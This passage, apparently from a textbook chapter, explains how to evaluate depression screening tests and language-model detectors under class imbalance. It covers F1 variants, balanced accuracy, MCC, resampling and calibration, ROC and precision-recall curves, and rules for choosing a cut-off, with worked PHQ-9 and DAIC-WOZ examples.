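The usual name for this result is the accuracy paradox. It follows from the way accuracy combines the two groups of patients:

accuracy = recall × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Accuracy weights recall and specificity by the size of each group, so among the 100 patients recall counts for 11% and specificity for 89%. The doctor who declares everyone healthy misses the 9 cases that the form would have found but avoids its 13 false alarms, so she classifies 4 more patients correctly than the form does. The rarer the illness, the more accurate this strategy is. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a condition that affects 1% of people, where calling everyone low-risk is 99% accurate.

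A test is more accurate than calling everyone healthy only if it produces more true positives than false alarms, which means its precision is above 50%. The PHQ-9's precision is 41% in this group. A test with 85% recall and 85% specificity has a precision below 50% whenever prevalence is below 15%, as it usually is in primary care.

The paradox also appears in interview data, where depression is more common. In *Dep-LLM*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial language models to judge the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The models' scores are consistent with the 47 test interviews, 14 of which count as depressed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 all had an accuracy of 70.2%, the same as a program that called all 47 participants healthy. But their other scores correspond to finding 12, 9 and 8 of the 14 depressed participants respectively, each with as many false alarms as true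 positives. Accuracy was therefore the same for a model that missed 2 cases and one that missed 6.

### F1 and F-beta

Macky Aleagha and colleagues warn about this problem in their review of depression detectors and recommend F1 when one group is much larger than the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It can also be calculated directly from the counts:

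F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + missed cases) = 18 / (18 + 13 + 2) = 0.55

The doctor who declares everyone healthy has no true positives, so her F1 is 0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If she flagged all 100 patients instead, she would have 100% recall and 11% precision. Their ordinary average is 0.56, but F1 is only 0.20.

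The F-beta score is a general version for people who care more about one of the two measures:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The F-score treats recall as β times as important as precision, and F1 is the case where β = 1. The PHQ-9's F-score is 0.68 with β = 2 and 0.45 with β = 0.5, because its recall is higher than its precision.

### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

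Two other measures use all four counts. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2 = (0.82 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.84

Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight whatever their size, so each of the 11 people with depression counts as much as about 8 of the 89 without it. Declaring everyone healthy scores 0.50, as does flagging everyone or, on average, tossing a coin.

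The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the flag and the true state, with yes written as 1 and no as 0. With TP, TN, FP and FN standing for true positives, true negatives, false alarms and missed cases:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC = (9 × 76 − 13 × 2) / √(22 × 11 × 89 × 78) = 658 / 1,296 = 0.51

It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Random flagging gives about 0.

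### The limits of F1

F1 leaves out the true negatives, and the PHQ-9 results from the earlier groups show the consequence.

| Group | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 screened patients | 85% | 89% | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 730 heart patients | 90% | 96% | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 153 psychiatric patients | 64% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

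F1 puts the psychiatric clinic first, because precision and recall were both highest there. Balanced accuracy puts it last, because specificity was only 50%.

F1 also sets how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional case found, a trade-off no clinician has chosen. Suppose the doctor could find the 2 missed cases by lowering the cut-off. F1 would stay at or above its present 0.55 if this added up to 5 false alarms, and fall if it added 6. Finding one more case raises F1 only if it adds fewer than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. That limit is about 2.7 for the PHQ-9 here, but only about 1.4 for a test whose F1 is 0.85. Nothing about depression justifies accepting fewer extra false alarms per case found when the test is better. A clinic that picks its cut-off to maximise F1 accepts this trade-off anyway. F-beta lets the clinic change the trade-off, but someone still has to justify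 the β.

The third limit is that F1 changes with prevalence, even when recall and specificity stay the same. The next table shows this for a test with 85% recall and 85% specificity.

| Prevalence | F1 | F1 of flagging everyone | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

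An F1 of 0.85 from a balanced sample and an F1 of 0.53 from a general practice can therefore describe the same test. The MCC also drops, but less steeply. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the MCC as robust to class imbalance and reports it in place of F1 for detectors that read people's accounts of happy and distressing memories. In the paper's main group of 3,699 people, 15.2% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The best detector at that cut-off had an MCC of 0.43. A test with 85% recall and 85% specificity would get 0.58 in a group where the same share scored 10 or more.

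The column for flagging everyone gives the number that any F1 has to beat. If p is the prevalence, flagging everyone has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so:

F1 of flagging everyone = 2p / (1 + p)

Calling everyone depressed gives an F1 of 0.46 on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, where 14 of 47 people were depressed. No way of flagging people at random does better on average. Lyu and colleagues gave the interviews to 21 open language models with a plain prompt, and 7 of the models scored below that baseline, with an F1 between 0.38 and 0.45.

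### Three F1 scores from one set of counts

So far F1 has meant the score for the depressed group, but researchers can also calculate it for the healthy group. The 76 true negatives then count as correct detections, and F1 is 2 × 76 / (2 × 76 + 13 + 2) = 0.91. Papers combine the two scores in two ways. The macro average is their plain mean, (0.55 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.73. The weighted average weights each score by its group's share of the people, 0.11 × 0.55 + 0.89 × 0.91 = 0.87.

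| | PHQ-9 | Calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|
| F1, depressed group | 0.55 | 0 |
| F1, healthy group | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Macro average | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A paper can report any of the three scores in the first column (0.55, 0.73 or 0.87) simply as "F1". The weighted average counts each group by its size, which brings back the problem F1 was meant to solve. By that measure, calling everyone healthy scores 0.84, almost as high as the PHQ-9.

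Lyu and colleagues report all three versions of F1, which shows how much they can differ. Their method, Dep-LLM, prompts a language model to assess an interview under five themes, such as family and work, and combines the answers according to the model's confidence in each. The best version of Dep-LLM scored 0.741 for the depressed group, 0.818 as a macro average and 0.849 as a weighted average. These scores correspond to finding 10 of the 14 depressed participants, missing 4 and raising 3 false alarms.

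The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, the language model MentalBERT beat the related MentalRoBERTa on weighted F1 (0.768 to 0.712) but lost on F1 for the depressed group (0.621 to 0.667). The scores correspond to MentalBERT finding 9 of the 14 depressed participants with 6 false alarms, and MentalRoBERTa finding all 14 with 14 false alarms. Someone choosing a screening tool might well prefer MentalRoBERTa despite its lower weighted F1.

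Researchers can average recall in the same way, which is even more misleading. Arcan and Niland (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, used weighted scores for detectors that read DAIC-WOZ interviews in passages of up to 50 words. Weighted recall averages the share of each group classified correctly, weighted by group size, so it equals accuracy. Their basic depression detector had a weighted recall of 0.805. Together, its scores correspond to a detector that found only about 35% of the depressed group's passages, in a test set where those passages made up about 20% of the total. Calling every passage healthy would therefore also have scored about 0.80.

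### Training on unequal groups

Class imbalance affects a detector's training as well as its evaluation. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all examples. If 89 of every 100 examples are healthy people, most of that total comes from them, so the model gives few people a score above 0.5. Developers can correct for this in several ways.

- **Class weights** multiply the penalty for errors on depressed examples. With 11 depressed and 89 healthy people, a weight of about 8 makes the two groups count equally.
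- **Random oversampling** copies depressed examples until the groups are the same size.
- **Random undersampling** throws away healthy examples instead. On the 180 usable DAIC-WOZ participants, it would discard 70 of the 125 who do not count as depressed.
- **SMOTE** (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) invents new cases between real ones. It picks a case, picks one of the five most similar cases, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. If sad words make up 2% of one patient's visit and 4% of another's, the invented patient might have 3.2%.
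- **Generated text** uses a language model to write what a depressed person might say.

The first four usually raise recall and lower precision at a threshold of 0.5. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues give an example from ovarian cancer, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Their model had about 30% recall and 96% specificity when trained on the original data. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, recall was between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%. These figures imply that precision fell from about 67% to about 44% in the test set of 674 women.

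The team got a similar gain in recall without changing the training data, by lowering the original model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.192, the share of women with cancer in the training set. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases above other people, was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. The resampled models gave everyone higher scores but were no better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it.

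By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, training a model on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people multiplies everyone's predicted odds of depression by the ratio of healthy to depressed people in the original data. At 11% prevalence, that ratio is 89/11, or about 8. A patient whose real chance of depression is 20% has odds of 0.25, which the model raises to 2.0, giving a score of 67%. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores therefore flags the same people as a threshold of 0.11 on the old ones. Keeping the original data but weighting depressed people 8 times as heavily in training has the same effect.

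### What the remedies do to calibration

A doctor who reads 67% as a probability will be badly misled if the real chance is 20%. The remedies harm calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the ovarian cancer models, resampling inflated the predicted odds of cancer roughly 3.7 to 4.5 times, close to the 4.2 implied by the ratio of the groups.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, but none of the datasets concerned depression. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE did not systematically improve ranking, and they raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The increase was larger in one dataset on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected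 4% of the people in it. A model trained on the original data scored 0.027, compared with 0.162 after random oversampling. Predicting a 4% probability for everyone would have scored 0.038.

The damage to calibration varies. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that for models built from many decision trees, SMOTE added only 0.009 to the calibration error (roughly the average gap between predicted and observed rates). Undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset where one class outnumbered the other by 70 to 1. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports much larger increases from SMOTE at a prevalence of 11.4%, close to that of the 100 patients. The error rose from 0.018 to 0.179 for its logistic regression and from 0.030 to 0.129 for a tree-based model. The type of model therefore does not fully explain the difference, so developers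 who use SMOTE have to measure the damage on their own data.

Developers can often repair the scores by fitting a correction that maps them to observed frequencies. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that one such correction cut the error by up to 66%. But Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cite simulations in which recalibration did not always work. In their benchmark, SMOTE usually improved the balance between recall and specificity, but with two strong kinds of model, a tuned threshold improved it more without changing the probabilities. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE. Training on the original data and then moving the threshold therefore looks like the better default, and Andersen and colleagues recommend it.

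This evidence concerns data in tables, such as laboratory values or the word percentages that Chen and colleagues used for clinic visits. Much less is known about models that work directly on speech or text, but one test of generated text was discouraging. Arcan and Niland had GPT-3.5 Turbo write between 10,000 and 1 million extra training examples for their depression detector. Weighted F1 was 0.792 without them and between 0.776 and 0.790 with them. Arcan and Niland credit the synthetic data with improving recall, and weighted recall did rise, from 0.805 to 0.814 in one version with 10,000 examples. But the other scores show that the share of depressed passages the detector found fell from about 35% to about 25%, and accuracy rose only because it raised fewer false alarms.

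### Resampling before the split

Developers who resample have to split the data first. They normally set some people aside as a test set and train on the rest, so that the test measures performance on people who were not in the training data. If they resample before splitting, the two sets are no longer separate.

Suppose a team copies the records of the 55 depressed DAIC-WOZ participants until there are 125, to match the 125 other participants. Each depressed person now appears two or three times. If the team then randomly assigns 80% of all the records to training and 20% to testing, about 86% of the depressed test records will have an exact copy in the training set. A model can classify these records correctly by recognising the person, even if it has learned nothing about depression. SMOTE causes a subtler version of the same leak, because an invented training case may lie very close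 to a real person in the test set.

Records from depressed people also now make up half of the test set instead of about 30%. For a test with 85% recall and specificity, that change would raise precision from 71% to 85% and F1 from 0.77 to 0.85, before counting any help from the copying.

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) examined this mistake in research on premature birth. Many studies had reported near-perfect predictions from a public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. The team identified 11 studies that appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. The team then reimplemented their methods. Intharah and colleagues report that the near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split first. They also estimate, from a random sample of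 300 published uses of SMOTE, that 37% make the same mistake.

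## How moving the threshold trades missed cases for false alarms

Van den Goorbergh's team got the ovarian cancer model to detect far more tumours by lowering its threshold, without retraining it. A clinic can likewise lower the threshold for a positive PHQ-9 screen from 10 points to 8. It will find more of its depressed patients but also flag many more people who are not depressed, because the two groups' scores overlap.

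### Two overlapping groups

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores of the 44,503 people whose records Negeri and colleagues pooled. The 4,541 people with depression averaged 13 points, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6. Their scores are close to a bell curve, with the middle half between 9 and 18. The 39,962 people without depression averaged 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Their scores cluster near zero and trail off toward higher values, with a median of 3 and the middle half between 1 and 6.

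At a cut-off of 8, the form flagged 80.4% of the cases and did not flag 82.0% of the others. In this pool, that meant about 3,650 cases found, 890 missed and 7,190 false alarms. A clinic would have to lower the cut-off into the range where most healthy people score to find the 890 missed cases, and raise it into the range where most cases score to avoid the 7,190 false alarms.

### Recall and specificity at each cut-off

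Negeri and colleagues had individual records, so they could calculate recall and specificity at every cut-off from 5 to 15 in every study, regardless of which cut-offs the original researchers had published. They left out people recruited in psychiatric settings or because of known symptoms.

The table gives results for the 47 studies that used a semistructured interview. These studies covered 11,234 people, including 1,528 with depression. The last three columns apply the rates to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have depression.

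| Cut-off | Recall | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 53% | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| 6 | 97% | 61% | 3 | 351 | 22% |
| 7 | 95% | 68% | 5 | 288 | 25% |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| 9 | 89% | 80% | 11 | 180 | 33% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| 11 | 81% | 88% | 19 | 108 | 43% |
| 12 | 75% | 90% | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| 13 | 67% | 93% | 33 | 63 | 52% |
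| 14 | 61% | 94% | 39 | 54 | 53% |
| 15 | 52% | 96% | 48 | 36 | 59% |

Recall at a threshold of 10 is higher here than in the whole pool because the whole pool also includes studies with fully structured interviews. In the whole pool, about a quarter of cases scored 9 or less, so a threshold of 10 misses them.

As a clinic lowers its threshold, each additional case it finds comes with more false alarms. Going from 15 to 14 finds 9 more cases and adds 18 false alarms, or 2 per case. Going from 10 to 9 finds 4 more cases and adds 45 false alarms, or about 11 per case. Going from 6 to 5 finds 1 more case and adds 72 false alarms. This happens because each step down adds patients with a lower score, and depression is rarer among them than among those who score one point higher.

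These figures are averages over many studies. At a cut-off of 10, the 95% confidence interval for recall corresponds to 11 to 21 missed cases. A clinic's own results could fall well outside that range, because Negeri and colleagues calculated much wider intervals for a single new study.

The same cut-off produces different error rates in different groups of patients. Specificity was a median of 5 percentage points higher in people aged 60 or over than in younger people, across cut-offs and interview types, and a median of 3 points higher in men than in women. If each age group included 900 people without depression, a 5-point difference would mean 45 fewer false alarms among the older patients.

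### What happens as the threshold rises

Raising the cut-off from 10 to 11 removes anyone who scored below 11 from the flagged group and adds nobody. Any cases among those removed become missed cases, so recall falls or stays the same. Any people without depression among them stop being false alarms, so specificity rises or stays the same. The same holds for a detector that scores clinic visits from 0 to 1, and for any other test with a threshold. If a published table shows recall rising with the cut-off, its rows must come from different people.

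Moving the threshold between flagging nobody and flagging everybody only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, so a clinic needs a better test to reduce both.

Precision usually rises with the threshold, but not always. It rises when the people no longer flagged include a smaller share of cases than the flagged group as a whole. Among the 1,000 patients, 31 score exactly 10, and only 4 of them (13%) have depression, compared with 39% of everyone flagged. Raising the threshold to exclude these 31 patients increases precision from 39% to 43%.

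Raising the threshold lowers precision if the people who are no longer flagged include a larger share of cases than those who still are. Suppose a detector ranks ten patients, two of whom are depressed, and puts the depressed patients second and third. Flagging the top three gives a precision of 67%, flagging the top two gives 50%, and flagging only the top one gives 0. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, a computational biology paper, calls the extreme version "perverse retrieval", in which a system tends to pick out the wrong items first. In a large group scored with a sensible test, precision rises fairly steadily with the threshold, as it does in the table. Exceptions tend to occur at high thresholds, where precision depends on a handful of people.

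### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. For the PHQ-9, a cut-off of 15 gives the point (0.04, 0.52), a cut-off of 10 gives (0.15, 0.85) and a cut-off of 5 gives (0.47, 0.98). The curve starts at (0, 0), where the form flags nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everybody.

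A test that scored people at random would flag the same share of people with and without depression at every threshold, so its curve would be a straight diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect test would reach the top left corner, where it flags every case and raises no false alarms. The better a test separates the two groups, the closer its curve comes to that corner.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. Joining the eleven PHQ-9 points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.91, close to the 0.90 that Negeri and colleagues report. They found 0.88 in studies that used a brief structured interview, the MINI, and 0.84 in those that used other fully structured interviews.

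The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). With an AUROC of 0.90, the PHQ-9 ranks such a pair correctly nine times out of ten, counting a tie as half correct.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though anyone following the model would then advise against surgery for women at extremely high risk. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

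A large part of the area under the ROC curve can come from thresholds that no clinic would use. About 0.52 of the PHQ-9's area of 0.91 comes from cut-offs of 5 or lower, which would flag at least 47% of people without depression.

### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. At 10% prevalence, the PHQ-9's curve passes through 52% recall and 59% precision at a cut-off of 15, 85% recall and 39% precision at a cut-off of 10, and 98% recall and 19% precision at a cut-off of 5. It ends at 100% recall and 10% precision, where the form flags everyone.

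If a screening tool assigned scores at random, the people it flagged would include, on average, the same share of cases as everyone tested. Its precision would equal the prevalence at every level of recall, so the chance line on a precision-recall plot is horizontal, at the height of the prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of one case for every ten non-cases, which puts the line at 0.09. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall, so its chance level is also the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.40 would be very good in a group where 5% are depressed but worse than random in a group where half are.

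The PHQ-9's AUPRC depends partly on cut-offs above 15, which the table does not cover. If precision at those cut-offs is between 59% and 100%, the AUPRC at 10% prevalence is between about 0.51 and 0.72. At 5% prevalence, the whole precision-recall curve is lower, and precision at a cut-off of 15, for example, falls from 59% to 41%. The ROC curve stays the same because neither of its axes depends on how common depression is.

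McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that make the relationship between the two areas precise. Set the threshold at the score of each case in turn, note the false positive rate and the share of everyone flagged, and average over the cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

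Apart from the prevalence, the AUPRC differs from the AUROC only in dividing the false positive rate by the share of people flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers the AUPRC more than one further down. All false alarms lower the AUROC equally.

Return to the ten patients, two of them depressed. Detector A ranks the depressed patients first and fourth. Detector B ranks them second and third. Each detector puts a case above a non-case in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. Their AUPRCs differ:

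- Detector A has a precision of 1/1 when it reaches its first case and 2/4 when it reaches its second, an average of 0.75.
- Detector B has a precision of 1/2 and then 2/3, an average of 0.58.

A clinic with time to assess only one patient should use detector A, which ranks a depressed patient first. A clinic that can assess three should use detector B, because it would find both depressed patients while detector A would find only one. Detector A has the higher AUPRC, but it is the better choice only for a clinic that flags very few people.

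### How a good AUROC can hide poor precision

The AUROC compares one case with one non-case at a time, so it does not reflect how far non-cases outnumber cases in a clinic. The PHQ-9 has an AUROC of 0.90, but at a cut-off of 10 and 10% prevalence, 61% of its flags are false alarms. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in medical imaging, reports a simulation of a rare condition in which a classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision (a standard estimate of the AUPRC) of only 0.32.

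A model with a good AUROC can also have poor recall. *SIGMA* describes a model that estimates people's PHQ-8 scores from E-DAIC interviews, using a cut-off of 10. On the 56 test participants, its AUROC was 0.89, almost the same as the PHQ-9's, but its recall was 59% and its specificity 90%. When the researchers averaged its estimates over several training runs, it missed 10 of the 21 people who screened positive on the questionnaire, including three with scores from 16 to 19. The model ranked people well, but its estimates were too close to the middle of the scale, so it gave some severely affected people scores below 10. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but the threshold the researchers chose using the 56 development interviews did not improve the test results, and the sample was too small to set one reliably.

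High precision can be misleading where depression is common. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) tested a model on people who were already seeking help, 80% of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The model's precision was 91% and its recall was 92%. However, flagging every user would have given a precision of 80%, and the model wrongly flagged 36% of the users who scored under 10. With the same recall and specificity, its precision would be only 22% in a general practice where 10% of patients scored 10 or more. The model's AUROC of 0.88 is a better guide to how well it separates users who score 10 or more from those who score lower.

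Researchers disagree about whether to report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead, because people who see a curve near the top left corner tend to take its high specificity to mean that most flags are correct. They prefer the precision-recall plot, which shows what fraction of flags are correct. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is not misleading, since it measures only ranking. They advise against the AUPRC because it has no clear interpretation, changes with prevalence and ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine.

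McDermott and colleagues also reject the common claim that the AUPRC is the better measure for rare conditions, and they raise a concern about fairness. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% prevalence, and repeatedly chose small changes to a model's ranking by their effect on either the AUPRC or the AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was clearer where the groups' prevalences differed more. Depression was about three times as common among English women aged 16 to 24 as among those aged 75 and over. Developers who select a depression detector by its AUPRC could therefore end up with one that works less well for older women.

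*Resolving power* (2023) explains that the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area matters less when one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, because both areas then rank that detector higher. When the curves cross, the better detector depends on the threshold, so neither area can show which one to use. The same paper adds that a precision-recall curve from a small sample with few cases is an imprecise estimate of the true curve, which is a problem for datasets as small as DAIC-WOZ. The useful figures for a clinic are recall and specificity at the threshold it will use, and the precision they give at its own prevalence.

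### Language models that answer yes or no

Many researchers ask a language model whether a person is depressed and get a yes or no instead of a score. The answer depends on an implicit threshold that nobody chose or recorded. Each combination of model and prompt therefore gives one point on the ROC plot rather than a curve. The developer can reword the prompt and measure again, but cannot adjust the threshold directly.

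Ling and Chorney (2026), in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, a conference abstract in *European Psychiatry*, tested models small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, so that transcripts can stay on site. They used versions of Gemma3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Phi3 and LLaMA3.2, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model classified every DAIC-WOZ transcript as depressed (1) or not depressed (0) ten times. Recall was highest for gemma3:1b (92.9%), while deepseek-r1:14b had the highest precision (46.2%), specificity (72.9%) and accuracy (67.7%). The highest F1 was 56.4%, from gemma3:12b.

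Gemma3:1b had the highest recall, 92.9%, and deepseek-r1:14b had the highest specificity, 73%, but no model achieved both. About 30% of DAIC-WOZ participants count as depressed, and at that prevalence deepseek-r1:14b's scores imply a recall of only about 55%. Since no model had an F1 above 56.4%, gemma3:1b must have wrongly flagged more than half of the participants who did not count as depressed. Because each model was measured at only one operating point, we can't tell whether gemma3:1b is worse at recognising depression or just more likely to classify anyone as depressed. Ling and Chorney conclude that these models are not yet good enough for clinical screening.

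The spread was even wider in Gulino and Petrucci (2026), *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*. They asked nine language models which of eight emotions, such as hopelessness and loneliness, appeared in Reddit posts that people had already labelled. The results therefore concern emotions in posts, not whether the writers had depression.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct labels found, per 100 present | False labels added |
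|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3:0.6b | 0.83 | 0.33 | 33 | 7 |
| gemma3:27b | 0.73 | 0.77 | 77 | 28 |
| samantha-mistral:7b | 0.56 | 0.90 | 90 | 71 |

All three models received the same instructions. Qwen3:0.6b labeled an emotion only when the evidence was strong, so it missed two thirds of the emotions present. Samantha-mistral:7b, a version of the Mistral model adapted for psychological conversation, found nearly all of them but added ten times as many false labels as qwen3:0.6b. Gulino and Petrucci consider high recall desirable in screening, where missing a case can do serious harm, but they judge samantha-mistral:7b's precision particularly low.

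Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, shows how much the threshold alone can contribute to such differences. Lin ran 880 set-ups on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, combining 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each set-up estimated the participant's PHQ-8 score and flagged anyone whose estimate was 10 or more. Lin then compared two models in their typical set-ups. The figures below are per 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire.

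| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Precision | 67% | 36% |

The two models rank people almost equally well, but Mistral 7B gives higher scores, so many more people cross the threshold of 10. Across all 880 set-ups, the share of people flagged ranged from 0 to 100%. It depended mostly on how far a set-up overestimated the PHQ-8 on average. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of overestimation raised the share flagged by about 13 percentage points.

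Changes unrelated to the patient also shifted the share of participants flagged. In some set-ups, the models answered with letters, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters shifted the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Telling the models to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported lowered the share by a median of 27 points. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. A clinic that updates its software could therefore change its balance of missed cases and false alarms without noticing.

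Because these set-ups produced scores, Lin could use questionnaire results from 40 participants to reset each threshold, making the share flagged match the share who screened positive. Among set-ups with an AUROC of at least 0.70, average accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two set-ups disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement came mainly from differences in ranking, which no threshold can fix. Lin tested only open models of up to 21 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may be more consistent.

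## How to choose the threshold

Lin made the language models comparable by resetting each threshold so that the share of people flagged matched the share who screened positive. When those shares are equal, there are as many false alarms as missed cases. A general practice that applied this rule to the PHQ-9, with 1,000 patients of whom 100 were depressed, would use a cut-off of 14 or 15 and miss between 39 and 48 of the 100. That may be fine for comparing models, but few doctors would choose it for their patients. Any rule for setting a threshold implies how many false alarms a clinic will accept to find one more case.

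The table applies five common rules to the pooled PHQ-9 rates, again for 1,000 patients with 100 cases. The last column shows the trade-off in lowering the cut-off to the chosen value from one point higher.

| Rule | Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | False alarms per extra case on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 8 | 8 | 234 | 18 |
| Highest Youden index | 10 | 15 | 135 | 6.8 |
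| Specificity of at least 90% | 12 | 25 | 90 | 3.4 |
| Highest F1 | 13 | 33 | 63 | 1.5 |
| At most 120 flags | 14 | 39 | 54 | 2.0 |

### The Youden index

The Youden index is recall plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one, and researchers often choose the cut-off where it is highest. For the PHQ-9, that cut-off is 10, with an index of 0.70, though 9 and 11 both reach 0.69.

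Youden's 1950 statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" is true only when half of the people tested have the condition, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed. Among the 1,000 patients, finding one more case raises recall by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900. The index therefore gives one case the same weight as 9 false alarms. In general, the ratio is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, which is 19 at 5% prevalence and 2.3 at the 30% found in DAIC-WOZ.

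Two clinics that both choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index may therefore be weighing missed cases against false alarms very differently without knowing it. Smits doubts that anyone's values vary with how common a disease is. An oncologist would hardly think a missed lung cancer less serious in a man than in a woman because more men have the disease. Smits objects to using the index by default, but accepts that many false alarms for each case found can be reasonable when a positive screening test leads only to a visit to the doctor.

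The best cut-off also depends on the reference standard. Levis and colleagues found that it was 8, not 10, across all 100 studies, and they suggest that mixing different kinds of diagnostic interview may be the reason.

### Maximum F1

Computer scientists more often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a model's scores are calibrated probabilities, this threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach.

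A short argument shows why. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (people flagged + cases)

Suppose the clinic flags one more person, whose probability of depression is p. The numerator of F1, which is twice the number of correct flags, rises by 2p on average. The denominator, which is the number of flags plus the number of cases, rises by 1. F1 therefore goes up only if 2p is larger than its current value, which means p must be more than half of F1.

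The AI screening tool had an F1 of 0.55 on the 100 patients. If that were the highest F1 possible, the threshold that achieves it would be a 27% predicted probability of depression, which makes finding one case worth about 2.7 false alarms. Maximizing the Youden index at 10% prevalence makes finding one case worth 9 false alarms.

Some odd consequences follow:

- F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 50%. Maximising F1 never treats a false alarm as worse than a missed case, whatever happens to the people flagged.
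- Whether a patient is flagged depends on the other patients. Someone with a 30% chance of depression is above the threshold where the maximum F1 is 0.55 and below it where the maximum is 0.70.
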